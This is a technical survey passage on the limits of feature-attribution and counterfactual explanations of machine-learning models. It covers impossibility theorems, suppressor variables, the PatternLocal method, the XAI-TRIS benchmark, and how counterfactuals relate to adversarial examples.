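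Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy when features don't interact, because their effects on the score add up. Suppose a prediction is 1 unit above the decision boundary, and changes to four features could lower the score by at most 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 2. We can let the first two vary, because together they lower the score by at most 0.8, but any three could lower it by 1.4 or more. Fixing the other two features is therefore sufficient to keep the prediction, and no smaller set is. For a neural network without interactions, a program can find each feature's largest effect with verification queries, which are computations that prove whether a network keeps its prediction throughout a region. The number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

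Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, proved that this shortcut fails when features interact, even if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few features. The task then becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks, because it requires deciding whether there is a small set of features such that every possible setting of the others leaves the class unchanged. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always decide this with polynomially many verification queries, and each query can itself be very slow. The theorem holds for some fixed group size, not necessarily two, so it leaves open whether pairs alone make the problem this hard.

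This is a worst-case result, and Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around it. One applies when interactions are sparse enough that the features fall into small clusters that don't interact with each other. An algorithm can then treat each cluster as a single unit and again needs few rounds of queries. On nine datasets with models built this way, the algorithm found smaller explanations on average than two greedy methods, which start with every feature and drop them one at a time. On German credit data, its explanations contained 31% of the features, compared with 66% and 55% for the greedy methods. Average times ranged from about 40 seconds to more than 14 minutes per explanation.

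Their other solution is a faster algorithm that lets a feature take different values in different parts of the model. Suppose the score is $A(x_1,x_2) + B(x_2,x_3)$. With $x_1$ and $x_3$ at their current values, $A = -2$ and $B = 3$ when $x_2 = 0$, but $A = 3$ and $B = -2$ when $x_2 = 1$. The total is 1 in both cases, so $x_2$ can't change the class. The algorithm adds the lowest value of each part, gets −4, and keeps $x_2$ in the explanation unnecessarily. Its explanations are still guaranteed to be sufficient, but their average size was the smallest on only four of the nine datasets.

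Both algorithms need a model whose interactions are explicit in its design, so they can't explain an ordinary trained network. The main experiments also let features vary only within a distance of 0.1, and a set that guarantees the class within that range may not guarantee it under larger changes. Refaeli and colleagues ran additional tests without this limit.

### An impossibility theorem

A list of scores can hide more than interactions. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can tell from the scores how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

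SHAP with independent replacement has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions on the model.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising feature $j$ by up to $\delta$ raises or lowers the output. The null hypothesis is that the model follows some rising curve $g_0$ within $\delta$ of the current value, and the alternative is that it follows a falling curve $g_1$. The user sees the scores $\phi$ and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(\phi)$. This probability may be 0 or 1, or the user may toss a coin. The quality of the test depends on its worst cases:

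$$\text{specificity} = \min_{f \text{ follows } g_0} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min_{f \text{ follows } g_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A user who ignores the model and rejects with probability 0.3 gets a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1, as they do for any blind guessing.

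The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline distribution must include some values of the feature that are more than $\delta$ from the current value. A single training example is enough, or a black image if the pixel in question is bright. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that follow $g_0$ or $g_1$ near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, every test that uses only the scores satisfies

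$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so its worst-case performance is no better than guessing.

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness makes the score equal to $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Take $x = 1$, $\delta = 0.2$ and a baseline that is always 0, so the score is $f(1) - f(0)$. One model is $f(z) = z$, which rises near the input. Another is $1.5z$ up to $z = 0.8$ and $2 - z$ after that, so it falls near the input. Both models output 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so both get a score of 1. The score therefore does not show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output.

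We could produce any other score by changing the function far from the input. If either model's value at 0 were 5 instead of 0, its score would be −4, although its behaviour near the input would not change. With a baseline distribution, the change has to shift the average output instead of the output at one point. A user who sees the same score for the rising and the falling model must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both. Specificity is then at most $1 - p$ and sensitivity at most $p$, which proves the theorem. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because we can put the changed function into a model that adds up one function per feature.

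None of these counterexamples contains an interaction, so every pair score is zero and interaction scores would not help the user tell them apart.

The theorem also applies to whether the output responds to a feature at all, because a flat curve can get the same score as a sloping one. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that the scores can't establish this conclusion without further knowledge of the model, though it doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

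### Small changes and wrong signs

The plain gradient doesn't satisfy completeness, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that it can be a reliable test of whether a feature matters if the change is small enough, while SHAP and integrated gradients can fail even for such small changes because they also depend on the distant baseline. But in their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model. The function $A(z - x)^2$ has a slope of zero at $x$ however large $A$ is, but moving $\delta$ away from $x$ changes the output by $A\delta^2$. The gradient is therefore reliable only if the user knows how sharply the model can curve, which agrees with Günther and colleagues' result on gradients.

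A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score and the slope have opposite signs in a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $n$ at least 2. They drew $a$ from a standard normal distribution and set the input to 1. The signs differ in 25% to 50% of the models when the baseline has a mean of 0 and an average $x^n$ between ½ and 1. With $a = 1$, $n = 2$ and an average $x^2$ of 0.6, for example, the slope at the input is $2 - 1 = 1$, but the score is $0 - 0.6 = -0.6$. The negative score correctly reflects an output below the baseline average, but someone who used it to decide how to change the feature would move it the wrong way.

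### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables of data on wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone, and three were standard sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained the predictions for 20 test examples.

To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example and set one feature to evenly spaced values within 10% of its range on either side of the original value. One task was to tell whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down. The other was to tell whether moving the feature made the output vary more than in 80% of comparison cases. They predicted each answer by checking whether the score, or its absolute value, exceeded each of 40 thresholds.

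SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost all of these experiments. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline set all features to their average than when it set them to their minimum. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to chance on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simpler, which would make their gradients a better guide to how their predictions change nearby.

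The tabular results are stronger evidence than the image results. On images, Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten pixels per test, but people usually read a saliency map for regions, and a single pixel seldom matters to a classification. Their version of LIME also added noise to individual pixels instead of removing patches, and it used only 100 samples to estimate a weight for every pixel, though even the smallest images had 784 pixels. Its poor results on images are therefore weak evidence about LIME as people normally use it. The failure of the plain gradient is harder to dismiss, because the task involved fairly small changes to one feature at a time, and the results were similar when they reduced the range from 10% to 1%.

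### Does the worst case matter?

One objection is that the theorem requires a test to work for every model in a very large class, while training produces only some of them, and perhaps never the bent functions. The experiments partly address this, since SHAP and integrated gradients still failed on these tasks with ordinarily trained models. But a method that fails in the worst case can still be useful on average, as the gradient was on some of the tables.

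Günther and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a different definition. They proved that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the model is a sum of such trees that each use one feature. SHAP values depend only on the average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep tree can confine its behaviour on those inputs to tiny regions and do anything elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the tree's depth, but without that knowledge, no number of explained inputs is enough.

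By this strict standard, an explanation is informative only if it rules something out with certainty. People usually learn about models from evidence that makes some possibilities less likely, and Günther and colleagues leave that kind of inference to future work. They explicitly reject the conclusion that local explanations are useless. An engineer looking for bugs can treat a high score as a lead and check it. The risk is greater for a patient or loan applicant who relies on the score and cannot check it.

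A defender of SHAP could also say that the theorem tests for something Shapley values were not meant to measure. A Shapley value describes a feature's average contribution relative to a baseline, and a score of ½ for each sensor is correct under both AND and OR. This is a good defence of the calculation, but not of practical uses that depend on what would happen if a feature changed, including advice to applicants and checks for watermarks.

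Another option is to give up completeness. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls it "overly restrictive" and keeps only linearity. It starts from models that output 1 inside a region and 0 outside, for which the right explanation seems clear, and combines their explanations to explain more complicated models. This avoids the conditions of the theorem but doesn't guarantee success. Plain gradients and LIME don't satisfy completeness either, and both sometimes did no better than chance in the experiments.

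### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to state exactly what they want to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a feature matters within a range, a program can try random values in that range and see whether the output changes. This never raises a false alarm, since the output of a model that ignores the feature stays the same. It can miss a narrow spike, but a limit on the model's slope rules out very narrow spikes. If the slope is at most $L$, the range has width $\delta$, and the smallest change that matters is $\varepsilon$, the chance of detecting an effect with $n$ random values is

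$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five values give a 92% chance. Knowing the limit on the slope would not fix SHAP or integrated gradients, because the counterexamples still hold for functions that bend only gently.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels under a watermark, with the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing the pixels one at a time would take far fewer runs, but it would miss an OR rule, in which any one of the pixels is enough to keep the output unchanged.

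## Inputs a model uses that carry no information about the answer

An accurate model may use a feature that carries no information about the answer, only to cancel noise in another feature. Running the model on altered inputs can show that its output depends on such a feature. People often conclude from this that the feature is evidence about the answer, for example that a marked region of a scan contains signs of disease, and they can be wrong even if the explanation describes the model correctly.

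### Two sensors with the same noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal $s$ plus interference $d$, and a second sensor records only the interference:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from brain recordings. One sensor records $x_1 = s + d$, where $s$ is the signal to predict and $d$ is independent noise, which might be the patient's heartbeat. A second sensor records only the noise, so $x_2 = d$. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are $(1, -1)$, so the second sensor counts as much as the first, although it carries no information about $s$. A feature like $x_2$, which is statistically independent of the answer but helps the model cancel noise in other features, is called a suppressor variable.

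A suppressor can get a larger weight than an informative input. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in $x_1$, but the noise in $x_1$ and $x_2$ is correlated. The best linear classifier gives $x_2$ twice the weight of $x_1$. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for $x_1$, 0.04 for $x_2$ and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves for a similar linear problem that most of the common explanation methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. The table shows this for $x_1 - x_2$ at the input $(3, 2)$, where $s = 1$ and $d = 2$. Here $s$ and $d$ are assumed to be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and the class changes when the output crosses 0.

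| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | −2 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −2 |
| Observational Shapley value | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Nearest class change | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Each method correctly measures something about $x_1 - x_2$, but it is a mistake to read these scores as a list of the features that contain the signal. The scores don't come from saturation, sampling noise or a local trap, since the linear model has the same slope everywhere.

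### Haufe's correction

The weights describe how to extract the signal from the features. To find out which features contain the signal, Haufe and colleagues reverse the direction and ask how much each feature changes, on average, when the model's output rises by one unit. For a linear model with weights $w$, the answer is

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^{\top}\Sigma w},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. The numerator contains each feature's covariance with the output, and the denominator is the variance of the output. For the two sensors,

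$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the output has variance 1, so the corrected scores are $(1, 0)$.

Haufe and colleagues tested the correction on simulated recordings from 64 channels, in which interference made up 60% of the data and the signal 10%. They trained three versions of a linear classifier and compared the weights and the corrected scores with the true pattern of the signal across the channels. The weights had correlations of 0.44 to 0.76 with that pattern, and the corrected scores 0.96 to 0.99.

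However, the covariance of each channel with the class label did just as well, and it can be calculated without a model. Haufe and colleagues prove that for weights fitted by ordinary least squares, the corrected scores are always proportional to these covariances. In that case the correction describes the data and adds no information about the model.

The correction also works only if the model has cancelled the noise. Suppose a worse model ignores the second sensor and outputs $x_1$. The covariances with the output are then 2 and 1, and the output's variance is 2, so the corrected scores are $(1, ½)$. The second sensor now scores ½ even though this model ignores it, compared with zero for the model that uses it. Haufe and colleagues warn that any noise left in the output will show up in the corrected scores, and they advise checking the model's accuracy before interpreting them.

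### PatternLocal

A nonlinear model has no single list of weights to correct. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a method called PatternLocal, which corrects the weights of a surrogate model instead. They illustrate it with three features made from two signals and one source of interference:

$$x = (s_1 + d,\; s_2 - d,\; d).$$

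The class depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so neither signal is informative alone. The best model computes

$$f(x) = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$$

and predicts the class from its sign. The third feature is a suppressor. At $(2, 1, 1)$, where $s_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 2$ and $d = 1$, the gradient is

$$(x_2 + x_3,\;\; x_1 - x_3,\;\; x_1 - x_2 - 2x_3) = (2, 1, -1),$$

so the suppressor appears to matter as much as $x_2$. PatternLocal corrects this in five steps:

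1. If there are too many features, group them, for example into image patches.
2. Fit a linear surrogate near the input with LIME, Kernel SHAP or the gradient. Call its weights $w$.
3. Apply the surrogate to the training examples, which gives an output $\tilde{y} = w^{\top}x$ for each.
4. Weight each example by its closeness to the input.
5. Divide each feature's weighted covariance with $\tilde{y}$ by the weighted variance of $\tilde{y}$, plus a penalty $\lambda$ that stabilises the scores when data are scarce.

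Gjølbye and colleagues use the surrogate's outputs instead of the true labels because the labels would explain the task, not the model. In the example, the surrogate's output is

$$\tilde{y} = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 = 2s_1 + s_2.$$

The interference cancels, so $\tilde{y}$ has no covariance with $x_3$. If all three sources have variance 1 and there is no penalty, its covariances with the inputs are $(2, 1, 0)$ and its variance is 5, so the corrected scores are $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$.

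### How local the correction can be

This calculation uses covariances from the whole dataset, as the derivation by Gjølbye and colleagues does. But the fourth step gives nearby examples more weight, which changes the covariances. If the data are normally distributed and the weights follow a bell curve of width $h$ around the input, the weighted covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma_h = \left(\Sigma^{-1} + \frac{I}{h^2}\right)^{-1},$$

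where $I$ is the identity matrix. For a very wide curve this is close to $\Sigma$. For a very narrow one it is close to $h^2 I$, which means that all the features vary equally and independently. Multiplying the surrogate's weights by $h^2 I$ changes only their scale, so the correction disappears.

| Width of the neighbourhood | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
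| 3 | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Close to 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 |

The last row is the gradient divided by 6. PatternLocal detects the interference because $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ vary together across the dataset, a pattern that hardly shows among very similar examples. Real data may differ, since correlations can persist among very similar examples if the features depend almost perfectly on each other.

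Widening the neighbourhood removes the suppressor by using the surrogate far from the input, where it no longer resembles the model. Across the whole dataset, the surrogate's output $2s_1 + s_2$ has zero correlation with the model's output $s_1 s_2$. A narrow neighbourhood keeps the surrogate accurate but brings the suppressor back.

Global structure removes the suppressor in Gjølbye and colleagues' example, although they state that the weighting prevents the explanation from reflecting such structure. In their simulation with 2,500 samples, the suppressor's average score was almost zero, as the formula predicts for a wide neighbourhood.

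### Images with known answers

Real photographs rarely come with a list of the pixels that carry information. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) therefore built a benchmark of 64 × 64 images that contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four square blocks. Each of its four tasks has 40,000 images.

| Task | What distinguishes the classes |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right |
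| Multiplicative | The same shapes, which scale the background instead of adding to it |
| XOR | Both shapes appear, either with the same sign (both added or both subtracted) or with opposite signs |
| Rotated | A T or an L at a random position and angle |

The background is either white noise, where every pixel varies independently, smoothed noise, where nearby pixels are correlated, or a photograph. With smoothed noise, pixels beside the shape become suppressors because they partly predict the noise covering it. A network can subtract that noise to make the shape clearer.

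Clark and colleagues tested 16 explanation methods on three types of model. Their measures included the share of the total score that fell on the shapes and the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to move the scores onto the correct pixels. Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. On the XOR and rotated tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that has no access to the model. Clark and colleagues note that the shapes in the rotated task stand out unusually clearly, which makes that task easier for an edge detector than most real tasks.

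These results show that the maps do not reliably locate the shapes. The maps may still represent the networks accurately, because the networks may use the background pixels.

PatternLocal did much better than the other methods on the XOR and rotated tasks, except on the rotated task with smoothed noise, where it beat the other explanation methods but two edge filters matched or beat it. In a further XOR test, Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse while PatternLocal stayed stable, which is good evidence that it reduces the effect of suppressors.

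The way Gjølbye and colleagues chose each method's settings still favours PatternLocal. They compared the method's maps with the correct pixels on a separate set of images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, including the width of the neighbourhood, while the plain gradient and the edge filters had none. Someone explaining a real network doesn't know the correct pixels and can't tune the settings this way, so PatternLocal may do less well in practice.

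### Artificial brain lesions

Gjølbye and colleagues also used real brain scans with artificial lesions, which a network had to classify as compact or irregular in shape. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of the total score that fell outside the lesions, so lower values are better for both. The last two columns count only scores above 0.9 out of a possible 1.

| Method | Distance, all scores | Share outside, all scores | Distance, high scores | Share outside, high scores |
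|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 97% | 0.102 | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 97% | 0.196 | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 89% | 0.166 | 54% |
| Laplace filter | 0.131 | 96% | 0.185 | 100% |
| Sobel filter | 0.137 | 95% | 0.276 | 100% |

With all scores included, PatternLocal was only slightly better than LIME and worse than both edge filters. With only the high scores, it had the lowest distance of any method, but integrated gradients put a much smaller share outside the lesions. The results for integrated gradients varied widely between scans, however. Gjølbye and colleagues conclude that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks, but their lesion results contradict this. They argue that the high scores are the more realistic test because people look mainly at the most important regions. That is reasonable, but integrated gradients still did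 better on one of the two measures in that test.

PatternLocal compares the same feature across many training examples, so it needs images that line up. This is roughly true of brain scans in a standard position but not of holiday photographs.

### Conspicuous features

Uninformative features other than suppressors also get high scores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was a clue to the class. In the second, half of each class had it, so it was uninformative but could act as a suppressor. In the third, no photographs had it.

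Clark and colleagues then compared the attribution scores for test photographs with and without the watermark. Whether a photograph had the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods marked that area, while the version used for training explained at most 3%. The methods marked the watermark even for networks trained on photographs without it, so suppression cannot be the main cause. They conclude that the scores mostly follow what stands out visually.

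This makes saliency maps less useful for debugging, since a high score on a watermark does not show that the network learned it as a clue. But the scores may still be partly faithful, because the watermark did affect the outputs of the networks trained without watermarks. They became slightly worse at separating cats from dogs when half the test photographs had one.

### Whether explanations should show suppressors

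*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that a feature should get a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the answer, a requirement it calls the statistical association property. In one example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who knows that the disease is unrelated to age might reject this sound model after seeing age marked as important. Similarly, a hiring model might give weight to an applicant's sex only to remove the influence of sex from another feature.

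The opposing view is that an explanation should show what the model uses. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes importance as influence on the model's decision from importance as a statistical relation to the target. Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional Shapley values supports the first. If the second sensor in the opening example broke and always read zero, the output would change from $s$ to $s + d$. An engineer who removed that sensor because its corrected score was zero would make the model less accurate.

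The two sides have different changes in mind. A change in the interference affects both sensors and leaves the output $x_1 - x_2$ the same, but a change in only the recorded value of $x_2$ affects the output. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question whether such a model "uses" the suppressor at all. Their doubt is reasonable when the interference changes, but not when a faulty sensor, a data-entry error or deliberate manipulation changes only one input.

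The proposed property also has a problem with interactions. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1, their product is independent of either feature alone. Under the property, an explanation of a model that predicts this product would have to give both features a score of zero. The XAI-TRIS benchmark avoids this on its XOR task by also counting pixels as important if they belong to the shapes that determine the class. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that testing features one at a time is not enough, although in their product example the features are 0 or 1, so each alone does carry information.

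They propose using causal knowledge instead. In their main example, a patient's blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on whether they do. But breakfast matters a great deal for interpreting the reading. With a glucose reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if $C = 20$ and below 0.01% if $C = 100$.

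Observational Shapley values therefore show large breakfasts as evidence against diabetes, which a reader could mistake for a health benefit. Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, calculates how much information breakfast would give about diabetes if someone set the glucose level artificially, so that it no longer depended on breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast would then give no information, so it gets a score of zero. This prevents the mistake, but the score no longer helps explain why two patients with the same glucose reading get opposite predictions. The method also requires a diagram of what causes what, which observational data generally can't provide.

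For a linear model, reporting both the weight and the corrected score would avoid the choice between them. A weight of −1 with a corrected score of 0 suggests that the model uses the second sensor to cancel noise. A weight of 0 with a corrected score of ½ shows that the model ignores the sensor but that its output still contains something the sensor measures.

Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve every user. They propose that researchers first ask users what they need to know, then define the problem mathematically and design a method to solve it. Researchers would then analyse the method theoretically and test it on data with known answers before improving other qualities such as robustness. Under this procedure, the statistical association property would suit a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but an engineer deciding which sensors to keep would need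 a different requirement.

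## Counterfactuals: why the search for the smallest change goes wrong

A counterfactual is easier to verify than a list of attribution scores, because anyone can check it by running the model on the changed input. But it is harder to find, and the search may end without a class change or with one that doesn't help the user.

### Three searches that fail

Suppose a lender scores applicants by their savings $s$, in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 0:

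$$f(s)=\begin{cases}-1 & s\le 1\\ -1+0.5(s-1) & 1<s\le 2\\ -0.5-0.25(s-2) & 2<s\le 4\\ s-5 & s>4\end{cases}$$

The score is flat up to £1,000, rises to a small peak at £2,000, dips, and then climbs to 0 at £5,000. The right counterfactual for every refused applicant is therefore savings of £5,000.

With a target of 0 and squared distance, Wachter and colleagues' method minimises $\lambda f(c)^2 + (c-s)^2$. If the search starts at the applicant's own savings, each step moves $c$ a little way downhill:

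$$c \;\leftarrow\; c - \eta\,\bigl[\,2\lambda f(c)f'(c) + 2(c-s)\,\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

An applicant with £500 is on a plateau. The slope $f'$ and the distance are both zero, so both terms in the bracket vanish and the search never moves, however large $\lambda$ is.

The search gets a little further for an applicant with £1,500. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the first three steps take $c$ to 1.65, 1.755 and about 1.83, and the search settles at 2 with a score of −0.5. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the score falls on both sides of 2. The search is stuck at a local optimum, as gradient descent was in the earlier two-feature example.

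Suppose the form also asks about pets and, because of an accident in the training data, the model adds 0.3 to the score for each one. An applicant with £1,500 and no pets would now reach the decision boundary with either £2,000 in savings or 1.67 pets. With two pets the score would be 0.1, so the lender would approve the loan. The search correctly returns this as the nearest class change by straight-line distance, even though owning pets does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

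Sometimes the plateau comes from the search method and not the classifier. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier method for networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. The earlier method multiplies each possible bond by an adjustable number. A missing bond is stored as 0, so adjusting its multiplier has no effect and the multiplier's gradient is always zero. The search can therefore delete bonds but never add one. The paper's own method makes the bonds themselves adjustable and adds a little random noise at the start.

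### Starting points and distances

To guard against local optima, Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. Whether this works can depend on $\lambda$ and the distance measure. The table shows where the search ends for the applicant with £1,500 under the earlier model without pets.

| Starting point | Distance | λ | End point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
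| 1.5 | Squared | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4.5 | Squared | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 4.5 | Squared | 10 | 4.68 | −0.32 |
| 4.5 | Absolute | 2 | 4.75 | −0.25 |

In the second row, the new starting point is beyond the dip, but the distance penalty pulls the search back to the small peak. Raising $\lambda$ afterwards moves the last two searches to £5,000 but leaves the first two at £2,000. Starting with a small $\lambda$, as is usually advised, can therefore undo the benefit of a good starting point.

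The distance measure also matters when the search succeeds. Wachter and colleagues asked what changes would lower one law student's predicted grade from above average to average.

| Distance | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam |
|---|---|---|
| Student's actual record | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared changes | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Absolute changes, adjusted for each feature's spread | 3.7 | 32.4 |

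The first counterfactual is impossible because a grade average can't be negative. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so without an adjustment the search treats a change of five grade points as small. The search also assigned some students a race of 0.3 or −1.0, though the data only use 0 and 1. Wachter and colleagues corrected this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keeping the closer result.

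### How hard the search is

Better search methods have limits because the problem itself is computationally hard. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021) proved that even deciding whether a counterfactual exists is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. They propose Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier model runs to choose the next input to try. Unlike gradient descent, it eventually converges on the best answer, but it may need many runs.

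*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, January 2026) collects the known results. Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for a linear classifier or a single decision tree, NP-complete for ReLU networks, and hard for the ensembles of models that researchers have studied.

They also proved that approximation is hard. Let $V$ be the lowest possible value of Wachter's objective for some input. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of at most

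$$2^{p(n)}\,V$$

for a ReLU network with $n$ units, whatever polynomial $p$ we choose. This holds even with one hidden layer, and similar theorems cover sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. The proofs turn 3-SAT, the problem of whether some set of true-or-false values satisfies a logical formula, into a search for a counterfactual.

These theorems are less relevant to everyday explanations than the size of the factor suggests. They assume that every feature is 0 or 1, so they don't cover pixels or incomes. They also concern the worst case. Because the objective combines the distance with the error in reaching the target, a poor value doesn't necessarily mean the suggested change is too large. Artelt and his co-authors note that searches which stop in local optima often produce useful explanations, and they recommend studying average cases. But a lender who has promised applicants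 the smallest possible change may need a simpler model.

### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that resembles real data but is misclassified by the model. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a loan applicant who gets approved by declaring two more pets than she has. The counterfactual in the pets example is almost the same change, and Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name".

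Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, made the comparison exact. If the score near the input is linear with weights $w$, then with suitable settings Wachter's method and two standard adversarial methods all make the same change:

$$\frac{t - f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

For the linear loan model with weights $(2,-1)$ and a score of 1, this gives the change of $(-0.4, +0.2)$ found earlier. On data about income and bail decisions, the two kinds of method also ranked the features by size of change in nearly the same order, with average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between methods of the same type. A linear model has only one shortest route to the boundary, so any method that looks for it should find it. The agreement therefore doesn't mean that the counterfactuals are deceptive.

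Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Some say the difference is purpose, because an attacker wants to hide the change and an explainer wants to show it. Wachter and colleagues say it is plausibility, since adversarial images often lie slightly outside the range of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider the two formally equivalent and think the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people.

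Freiesleben thinks a definition should not depend on anyone's intentions, and notes that attackers may also want realistic inputs. His main criterion for telling adversarial examples from counterfactuals is misclassification. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would still have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples, because it would never misclassify anything. A smaller difference, he adds, is that a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original. Otherwise it may include an irrelevant change, such as a different gender, which the applicant may mistake for a cause.

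The argument about the perfect classifier is convincing, but the criterion is hard to apply without knowing the right answer. People can see whether a changed digit is still a 3, but nobody can look up whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid a loan. Analysts often have to rely instead on whether the change is plausible and what the explanation is for.

Freiesleben also explains why the search finds so many adversarial examples in images. Training photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and photographs of different classes are usually far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore probably one of the many it never learned to handle. An engineer may still want to see this image, because the model does respond to it. But as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, the image doesn't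 show which features would have to change for a different decision.

### Class regions without training examples

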